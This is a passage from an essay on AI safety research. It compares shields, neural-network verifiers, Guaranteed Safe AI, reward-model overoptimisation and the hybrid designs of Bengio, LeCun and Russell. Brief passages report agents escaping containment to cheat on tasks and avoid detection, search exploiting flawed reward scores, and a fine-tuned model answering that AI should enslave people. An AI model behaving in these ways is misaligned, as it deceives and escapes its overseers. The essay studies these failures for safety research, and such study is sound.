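Commercial success doesn't settle whether the symbolic parts are necessary, because companies have other reasons to keep them. A route planner costs little to run and almost never makes a mistake, so Tesla would have little reason to replace it even if a network could learn the job. Tesla's service shows that a car can carry passengers without hand-written modules for recognising objects and planning movements, at least on the streets where Tesla operates. Someone would have to compare the same car with and without these modules to show that it is safer without them, and do the same with Waymo's checker to show that Waymo's car would be more dangerous without it.

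## Whether symbolic parts make a system safer

The safety case for hybrids is that people can read an explicit rule, change it and check that a system obeys it. If a town lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30, an engineer can change one number in a car's limiter and show that no command above 30 gets through. If the car instead uses a network that learned its speed from recordings, the engineer has to retrain the network and can test it only on a sample of streets.

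Readable rules make a system safer by less than it seems, because a system with correct rules can still take a reasoning shortcut and attach the wrong meanings to what its camera sees. A stronger claim for symbolic parts is that they can enforce a rule or prove that it holds, but this depends on the kind of part. Search, a common kind, may even make a system more dangerous.

### Blocking unsafe actions

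A shield is a program that stops a learner from taking any action that could lead it to break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action, both written in advance by people. The rule is in temporal logic, a notation with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

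In one of their tests, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid has to visit two coloured areas without hitting a wall or another robot that circles the centre. A smaller example shows the method. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of six squares, numbered from left to right, with a dead end beyond square 1 and a side door at square 3. A cart to the robot's right moves one square left after each of the robot's turns, and the two can't pass each other.

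The robot is at square 3 and is about to step left to square 2. If the cart is at 6, this is safe, because the cart moves to 5, the robot steps back to 3, the cart moves to 4, and the robot leaves by the door. If the cart is at 5, the same step makes a collision unavoidable. The cart moves to 4, and if the robot then returns to 3, the cart hits it. If the robot stays in the dead end, it can only delay the collision, for up to three turns.

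The method finds such traps by working backwards. It marks every position in which the robot and the cart have collided, then every position from which the robot can't avoid reaching a marked one. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to mark. The shield blocks moves into marked positions and allows all others, so the robot can step left when the cart is at 6 but not when the cart is at 5.

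If the real cart moves two squares at a time, the shield still allows the step to square 2 when the cart is at 6. The cart then jumps to 4, and the robot can no longer get out. The proof is still correct, but it covers only carts that move one square per turn. Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their mathematics by counting any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the shield.

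The calculation can also produce rules that nobody wrote. In another test, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. The method derives from these facts that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres.

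Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners in four settings. The shielded learners did at least as well in all four and usually learned faster. In a simple driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The shields for the two grid settings took two seconds or less to compute. A shield that replaces unsafe choices has to stay on after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked.

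These shields also had perfect information. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's internal state. A shield for a real car would have only a network's estimates of where the pedestrians are.

Researchers have since used shields with deep networks, as in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites shields for uncertain environments and for environments whose workings the designers don't know. Some of these shields rely on probabilities, so they can guarantee at most that a failure is unlikely, and only if the probabilities are right.

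### Proving facts about a network

A verifier examines the network itself and tries to prove that every input in some region leads to an acceptable output. Testing can't do this because there are too many inputs to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3072 versions of the picture, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

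Verifiers calculate with ranges instead. Suppose a value x inside the network lies between 0 and 1, and a later unit adds x and −x, which reach it by different routes. The sum is always 0. A method that tracks only ranges treats the two inputs as unrelated, so it calculates that the sum lies between −1 and 1. If it splits the range of x in half and treats each half separately, the result narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. The strongest tools keep a formula for how each value depends on the input, so that x and −x cancel, and split only where the formula is too imprecise. The number of cases can double with every split, so hard problems quickly become very slow to solve.

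*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for thirteen verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The organisers included the largest, an image classifier, to challenge the tools, and some of its problems allowed a change to only one pixel.

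Kaulen contributed six image networks that he had trained to be easier to verify, and the table shows four of them. A shift of 1/255 means every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed shift changes the answer.

| Pictures and allowed shift | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
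|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, with a wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Guarantees of this kind greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, far more than a network that can be certified against shifts of 8/255. The wider network was more accurate than the standard one but had a lower certified score. The verifier also ran out of time on more cases for the wider network, which could account for the whole difference in certified score.

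The competition also included two vision transformers. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights because transformers are hard to verify. The largest language models have more than a million times as many weights.

The certificates also cover only small disturbances. One set of problems, meant for indoor robots, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A sticker on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than 8 steps in 255, so none of the certificates in the table would cover it. A certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

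Verification is more useful when a network has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning than when its inputs are pixels, because nobody can write an equation for which sets of pixels show a pedestrian. One standard benchmark consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft. Another covers control tasks with two to six variables, in which a verifier checks whether a safety condition holds in every state within set bounds. Such a proof can cover everything the controller will meet if the equations for the machine's motion are right.

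The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They list one such answer from the winner and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months. But a clean record in one contest doesn't prove that a program is correct. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs in mathematics.

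### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from single networks to powerful AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In the water tank example, the model is the set of flow rates, the specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry, and the verifier is the backward calculation. The guarantee could be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

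The British research agency ARIA is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea. David Dalrymple launched it, originally to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote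 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The first round, which includes a project on medicine supply chains, will run to its end. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027.

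Software suits this method because a program is already a formal object, and a proof can refer to the exact code that runs. In an earlier American military project, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change isn't evidence that modelling physical systems failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems, where the idea is most in doubt.

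### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics of guaranteed safety object that harm to people can't be reduced to a formula. For example, an engineer can limit the grip force of a robot that lifts patients out of bed, but a patient can also suffer from being left in bed too long, being moved against their will or losing the strength to get up alone. Someone would have to list all these harms and decide how much of one to accept in order to avoid another.

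Ammann treats this as an open problem. The programme funds work on how the people affected by a system could deliberate over its specification and agree on acceptable risks. Supporters of the approach also reply more directly that nobody has to define harm in general. A specification for one machine can cap the probability of one bad outcome, such as a fall, compared with what would happen if the machine did nothing. This is a good answer for listed harms, but it offers no protection against others.

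The other main objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model. A complete model of the lifting robot's surroundings would have to include the strength of each patient's bones. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model needs to include only the effects that matter to the specification, and that where the designers are unsure, it can allow for more possibilities than will occur.

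The water tank shows the strength and the limit of this reply. Suppose the designers don't know the pump's power and allow for up to 10 litres per second instead of 2. Three seconds could then add 30 litres, so the valve may open only when the tank holds 69 litres or less. The tank is less useful but still safe. If they allow for 40 litres per second, opening the valve could cause an overflow at any water level, and keeping it shut could let the tank run dry, so no shield can guarantee both rules. A model of a frail patient that allows for every possible reaction would probably have the same problem, because the only provably safe action would be not to lift the patient.

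A machine could instead learn its world model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic summary of a predictive model while learning it, so that a verifier can reason about the summary and measure how far it departs from the learned model. This is a research proposal, though some of its components already exist. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can spread into its plans and persist as the model updates itself.

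Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs, and backup controllers that can take over. In the corridor, a monitor would detect a mismatch as soon as the cart moved two squares. By then the robot would be at square 2 with the cart at 4, and no backup controller could save it. A monitor helps most when the system still has a safe option after the mismatch.

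These replies are convincing for a machine with a few measurable quantities and a short list of ways to fail, but much weaker for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

### When search exploits a score

Search can make a system less safe, because a stronger search is better at finding options that score well but aren't good. The simplest case is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, a second network called a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is only an estimate of what people want.

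Researchers measure how strongly this selects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of the selected answers with that of the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of possible answers that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n answers, the probability density at u is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n answers, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 100, this is 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits).

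Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the real quality of the answers changes as n grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its labels. They then used the small models to select answers and the large one to score the selected answers.

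The true score rose at first and then fell, although the small models' own scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The table below applies it to an invented case, with α = 1 and β = 0.263, so that the peak comes at n = 100.

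| Answers to choose from | Divergence in nats | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers is worse than choosing from 10, and costs 6,000 times as much.

Simple random errors in the score wouldn't cause such a fall. If the errors were independent of true quality and both followed a bell curve, picking a higher score would always raise the expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. If the errors varied as much as quality itself, expected quality would rise by half the gain in score. A fall requires worse errors, such as those that occur when a large search reaches unusual answers that the reward model badly overrates. KataGo's search failed similarly because it relied on a network that misjudged rings of stones.

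Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, and using them to select outputs hardly helped.

Removing the search doesn't remove the danger if the model is still trained hard on the same judgements. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained the language model to earn a high score instead of selecting among its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Search does make it easy to increase the pressure after training, by raising n.

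More recent work asks how much selection a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the average gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. The safe divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

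Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-weight model in place of the human and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, while a straight line fitted badly. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. They note that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, can reduce the damage. They also cite a 2026 model by Marklund and others in which an agent that optimises its objective over a very large set of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

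### Exact checks and learned scores

The effect of a larger search depends on how answers are accepted. If every proof must pass Lean's kernel and the kernel is sound, a system can try a million proofs of a false theorem and none will pass, so extra search can only help it find a valid proof. If answers are chosen by a learned score, each extra candidate is another chance to find an answer whose score is too high. A larger search may well improve the average answer, as it does up to n = 100 in the table, but it gives no assurance about any particular answer. AlphaProof used a network to guide the search and Lean to check the proofs, so the network's errors could waste time but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

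Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted proof kernel is much harder for a model to exploit during training than a set of tests, because the model has to prove its code correct for every case.

But an exact checker enforces only what its specification covers. Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine those most carefully. The water tank was supposed to supply hot water, but its formal rules mention only the water level and the valve. If the learner also controlled the heater and were rewarded for saving energy, it could switch the heater off, and the shield would allow it. An engineer could fix this by adding one line about temperature, but would first have to notice the omission.

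## Which safety research each view favours

Engineers need better specifications to keep the water tank safe, but to find out why a language model deceived someone, they need to look inside the network or change how they train it. Nobody can fully fund every kind of safety research, so the choice of what to fund depends on which kind of system people expect to have to make safe. The dispute over hybrids bears on this, though less directly than it might seem.

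### If today's methods are enough

In 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic" for general AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If general AI is prosaic, dangerous future systems will be larger but similar to today's, so researchers can practise on the systems they already have.

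That favours training from human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour). Researchers already have plenty to study. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

Christiano also argued against waiting until the design is known. If the most likely design has a probability of 60%, work on it now has a 60% chance of being about the right one. Waiting would raise that chance to 100%, which would make an hour's work at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as useful. In general the limit is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. The argument is weaker for hybrids because the word covers so many designs. If the most likely of them has a probability of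 only 10%, waiting could make an hour's work up to ten times as useful.

Even if deep learning is enough, however, future systems may not resemble today's. LeCun expects networks to learn nearly everything, yet he wants to replace language models with planners that follow an explicit objective. Hybrid systems can also resemble today's. Claude Code is a hybrid by Marcus's definition, but its hardest part to trust is an ordinary language model.

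### If hybrids are needed

A hybrid planner gives safety researchers more to examine: its world model, the objective it plans for and the specification that limits it. Research on shielding and Guaranteed Safe AI covers these parts. Researchers also have to examine how the parts interact, because a system can fail even if each part passes its own tests.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) studies one such join, between a learned world model and the planner that uses it, and argues that the model's accuracy in predicting the next step is a poor guide to how well the system plans. One likely reason is that small errors build up as the planner feeds each prediction back in to get the next. The planner's search can also exploit the model's mistakes, as best-of-n selection exploits those of a reward model.

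*GURU* (2026) proposes a hybrid for spacecraft and nuclear reactors that treats the learned world model as one bounded component. The system runs symbolic checks on the model's output, and a gate blocks action when the situation is too unlike the training data. The gate matters more than the checks if the world model fails in an unfamiliar situation, because the checks would then rely on false predictions. But the gate depends on recognising unfamiliar situations, which is hard to do reliably.

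Research on neural networks remains just as urgent for hybrid systems, because in most of them a network still determines what the symbols refer to.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot might cross snow expertly but deliver to the wrong house. This kind of failure is more dangerous than a failure of skill, such as getting stuck in the snow, which is mostly a nuisance, because a capable system can do more damage.

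In the standard demonstration, from 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind added more cases. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points.

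The designers had rewarded the right thing each time, but the training data fitted two goals equally well, just as the four sums in MNIST-Half fitted two readings of the digits.

Writing the goal down explicitly in a hybrid system may not prevent this failure, but it makes the failure easier to detect. Suppose a planner has the explicit goal "reach the coin", and a vision network tells it where the coin is. If every training picture had the coin next to the right-hand wall, the network may have learned to output the wall's position instead, and the planner will go there. The goal is correct, but the network has learned the wrong meaning of "coin". An engineer can test for this by checking where the vision network marks the coin in a hundred new pictures, whereas a network trained end to end has no such output to inspect.

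In emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a network extends what it has learned much too far, whereas Marcus complains that networks don't extend it far enough. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a class on security. The model had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that would write such code.

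A checker could reject the insecure code, but no one has a specification of what counts as a hostile answer. Emergent misalignment is therefore mainly a reason to research how training shapes a network's general behaviour.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might produce a network that searches for plans internally, with an objective that matches the reward during training but differs from it later. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban shows that internal search can emerge from training, although that network plans for the goal its designers rewarded. The concern also applies to hybrids, because the neural network in a hybrid could learn its own search even if the system already has a search program written in readable code. People can read the reasoning a model writes out as text, but models are doing more of their reasoning internally.

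### Amplifying an overseer

Feedback from people works only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes a possible way around this limit. AlphaGo Zero improves by learning to imitate its own search, and Christiano suggested replacing that search with careful deliberation.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed this into iterated amplification, a training method that builds answers to hard problems from answers to easier ones. Suppose a town has to decide whether to replace a bridge. A person splits the question into ten smaller ones, about rust, traffic and so on, and an AI assistant answers each. The person combines the answers, and the assistant is trained to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can ask ten questions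 as big as the bridge question. After three rounds, one answer replaces 1,000 of the original small ones.

This method is attractive because nobody has to write a reward function for good decisions about bridges. If the assistant starts out aligned, and each round makes it more capable without changing that, the final system should be aligned too. Christiano thought that letting an aligned system think for longer might preserve its alignment, but that a tree search pursuing a simple goal in the real world would not.

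Alex Mennen criticised the analogy in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (2018), pointing out that people measure a Go program on a single scale, so its success can't show whether alignment survives as capability grows. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that every game of Go ends with a real winner, which stops the network from drifting away from reality, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense. Another commenter doubted that training an assistant to imitate the combined answers would be safe. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a system can be misaligned even if all its parts are aligned. His example was a group of helpers who each carry out one step of a mathematical optimisation without understanding what the calculation is for.

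Yudkowsky's objection is the hardest to answer, because splitting a question into small pieces hides its purpose from whoever answers each piece. DeepSeek-R1's training resembles Christiano's scheme in that the model learns from its own longer thinking. But that training relied on a program that could check the answers, and Christiano's scheme was meant for questions where no such program exists.

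### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's answer to the dispute is to let a network do the predicting and keep decisions about action in readable code. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a world model that proposes causal theories and an inference machine that answers questions from them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a fuller version, which works roughly as follows:

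1. Software sorts the training text. It records measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as "this person said X".
2. A network, the Predictor, learns to give probabilities to the statements that would explain this record. If many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.
3. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, much like steps in an argument, and the Predictor rates each of them.
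4. Before releasing an answer, ordinary code asks the Predictor whether the release would make a listed harm more likely, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The increase in the last step is a difference in log-odds:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the harm if the system answers, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates the risk from answering at 30%. If the risk without an answer is 1%, the increase is 3.7. If answering raised the risk from 1% to 1.1%, the increase would be 0.1.

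Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. LawZero compares the danger of a predictor making its own predictions come true to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. A predictor that learned only from a fixed set of past data would gain nothing by influencing events in this way.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the harm too far even with the check in place:

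P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among untrained Predictors with about the same error, some share is dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, and the safety argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly, and that experiments could show that R is not small but could not establish that it is.

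They argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. To harm 100 users through a mental health chatbot, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's replies to each user. If every misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, all 10,000 would occur with probability 10^(−20,000). They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example still makes harm seem too unlikely. If the Predictor had learned one false rule, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, it could make all 10,000 errors for that reason, and the relevant probability would be that of learning the rule. KataGo's repeated losses to rings of stones had a shared cause of this kind.

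So far the case is theoretical. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the sorting step but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves experiments to future work. According to 80,000 Hours's *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size. It had raised about $35 million, whereas a frontier model would cost billions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products are due in 2027, starting with a monitor that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models. Critics quoted by 80,000 Hours fear this will be too late to matter.

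*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises two further problems. First, a learner may be unable to tell causes from correlations without acting. This seems overstated, since the training data can include the results of experiments people have run. Still, a system that can't choose its own experiments may well learn more slowly. Second, an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The release check is meant to catch such answers, if the designers have listed the right harms.

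The 2026 safety case also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, which Bengio now wants to build. He told 80,000 Hours that one can query the Predictor for the probability that each action will achieve a goal safely, then act on the results. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the best learned score will tend to pick those whose safety the Predictor overestimates. Bengio believes that a modified form of training can extend the guarantees to these agents.

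### LeCun's objective-driven systems

LeCun puts the safety rules in the objective of a planner. LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, asked for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In simplified form, his planner looks for the actions a₁, a₂ and so on that minimise

Σ [C(sₜ) + G(sₜ)], where sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

F is a learned world model that predicts the next state s from the current state and an action. C measures how far a state is from completing the task, and G adds a large penalty for states that break a safety rule. For a robot carrying a kettle to a table, C could be the remaining distance to the table, and G could penalise any predicted state in which boiling water is near a child. An engineer could add a rule to G without retraining F. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, lists industrial control and healthcare among its intended uses.

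The states are lists of numbers that a network learns. Training can collapse, meaning that the network makes its predictions perfect by giving every picture the same list, which makes the list useless. *LeWorldModel* (2026) prevents this with a term in the training error that keeps the lists spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. With 15 million weights, it learned from raw pixels to perform simple simulated control tasks about as well as much larger systems, and it planned up to 48 times faster. *GURU* summarises proofs that such a model can recover the real quantities behind the pictures, provided the system's rules stay fixed and its noise is additive.

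Planning remains the weak point of JEPA world models. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, call the models' ability to support planning "limited". For example, if a robot is next to a wall and its target is just on the other side, the model may represent the two positions with similar lists of numbers, even though the way round is long. The team improved planning on simple tasks by training the network so that the distance between two lists reflects how long it takes to get from one state to the other.

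The safety of the design depends on C and G. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that the difficulty lies in the Intrinsic Cost, the fixed part of the objective that is supposed to make the system kind as well as useful. No one knows how to write it. In response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might help. Even the kettle rule is harder to implement than it looks, because G needs another network to recognise a child in a list of learned numbers.

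### Russell's well-founded AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to go further than either of them. He wants "well-founded" AI, which is built from parts with exact meanings, joined by rules that let engineers work out what the whole system will do. His main candidate is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes down how hidden causes produce observations and a general algorithm infers the causes from the observations.

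The best example is NET-VISA, a program that Russell, Nimar Arora and Erik Sudderth wrote about a decade and a half ago to detect nuclear tests from seismic signals. Its model states how often earthquakes and explosions occur, how fast their waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. If a station that should have detected an explosion didn't, the program counts that as evidence against one. In tests it missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use.

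Physicists already knew how seismic waves travel, so the programmers could write the model by hand. Nobody can write such a model for a conversation or a busy kitchen. If a network learned the model instead, the model's parts would no longer have exact meanings, and the main advantage would be lost.

### A delay or a jump

People who think deep learning lacks an essential ingredient often expect powerful AI to take longer. That would give slow work, such as writing specifications, time to mature. But finding the ingredient could also make progress more abrupt, because more computing power would be available by then. If computing power doubled every year and the search took eight years, there would be 256 times as much as at the start.

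Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", their term for one AI project suddenly overtaking the rest of the world. Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised parts from many companies. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky took the new Go program as evidence for his side. It played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler than its predecessors'. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design.

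Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting or linear regression, which also outperform people at what they do. In his view, software for broad tasks needs complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another is little evidence about whether one team could get far ahead at everything. He had argued in an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps and that big ones are rare.

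Yudkowsky described the Go program as "built entirely out of neural nets", which leaves out the tree search. The leap in Go came from a good way of combining a network with game-tree search, which programmers had used for decades. That gives people who favour hybrids a reason to take the possibility of a jump seriously. Hanson's point still limits how much we can infer from this case, because Go is a single narrow task with perfect rules.

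Yudkowsky has since written that systems came to generalise with even less architectural complexity than he expected, and that their abilities grew a great deal through scale alone. He thought this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at an intermediate level before any runaway improvement.

The missing ingredient may also arrive without any new discovery. Planners, proof checkers and search programs are all old, and better memory settings alone nearly tripled one model's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. If ordinary code can bring out that much ability at once, believing that something is missing is a poor reason to expect plenty of warning.

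### Research worth doing either way

No one has measured how much each kind of research would help, so the ratings here are judgements.

| Research | If deep learning is enough | If hybrids are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | High; it shapes the whole system | Medium; it shapes the network but not a written goal |
| Interpretability | High; goals and plans may exist only inside the network | High; the network still gives the symbols their meaning |
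| Evaluation and deliberate attacks | High | High; search did not protect KataGo |
| Learned scores that withstand search | High; training pushes against them | High; planners push against them |
| Supervising work that people can't judge | High | Medium; exact checkers can do part of it |
| Specifications and proof tools | Medium; they can check the code that networks write | High |
| World models | Low, unless networks plan with one, as LeCun wants | High |
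| Tests of the joins between parts | Medium; language models already use tools | High |

Work on interpretability, deliberate attacks and improving learned scores is the safest choice for a researcher who is unsure about hybrids, because it will be useful whichever view is right.

Specifications and proof tools deserve more support from believers in deep learning than their association with the hybrid view suggests, because people need exact checkers for output too long to read, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. World models are the riskiest choice for a safety researcher, because ten years of work on them will do little for safety if the systems that matter turn out to be language models that plan in ways nobody designed.
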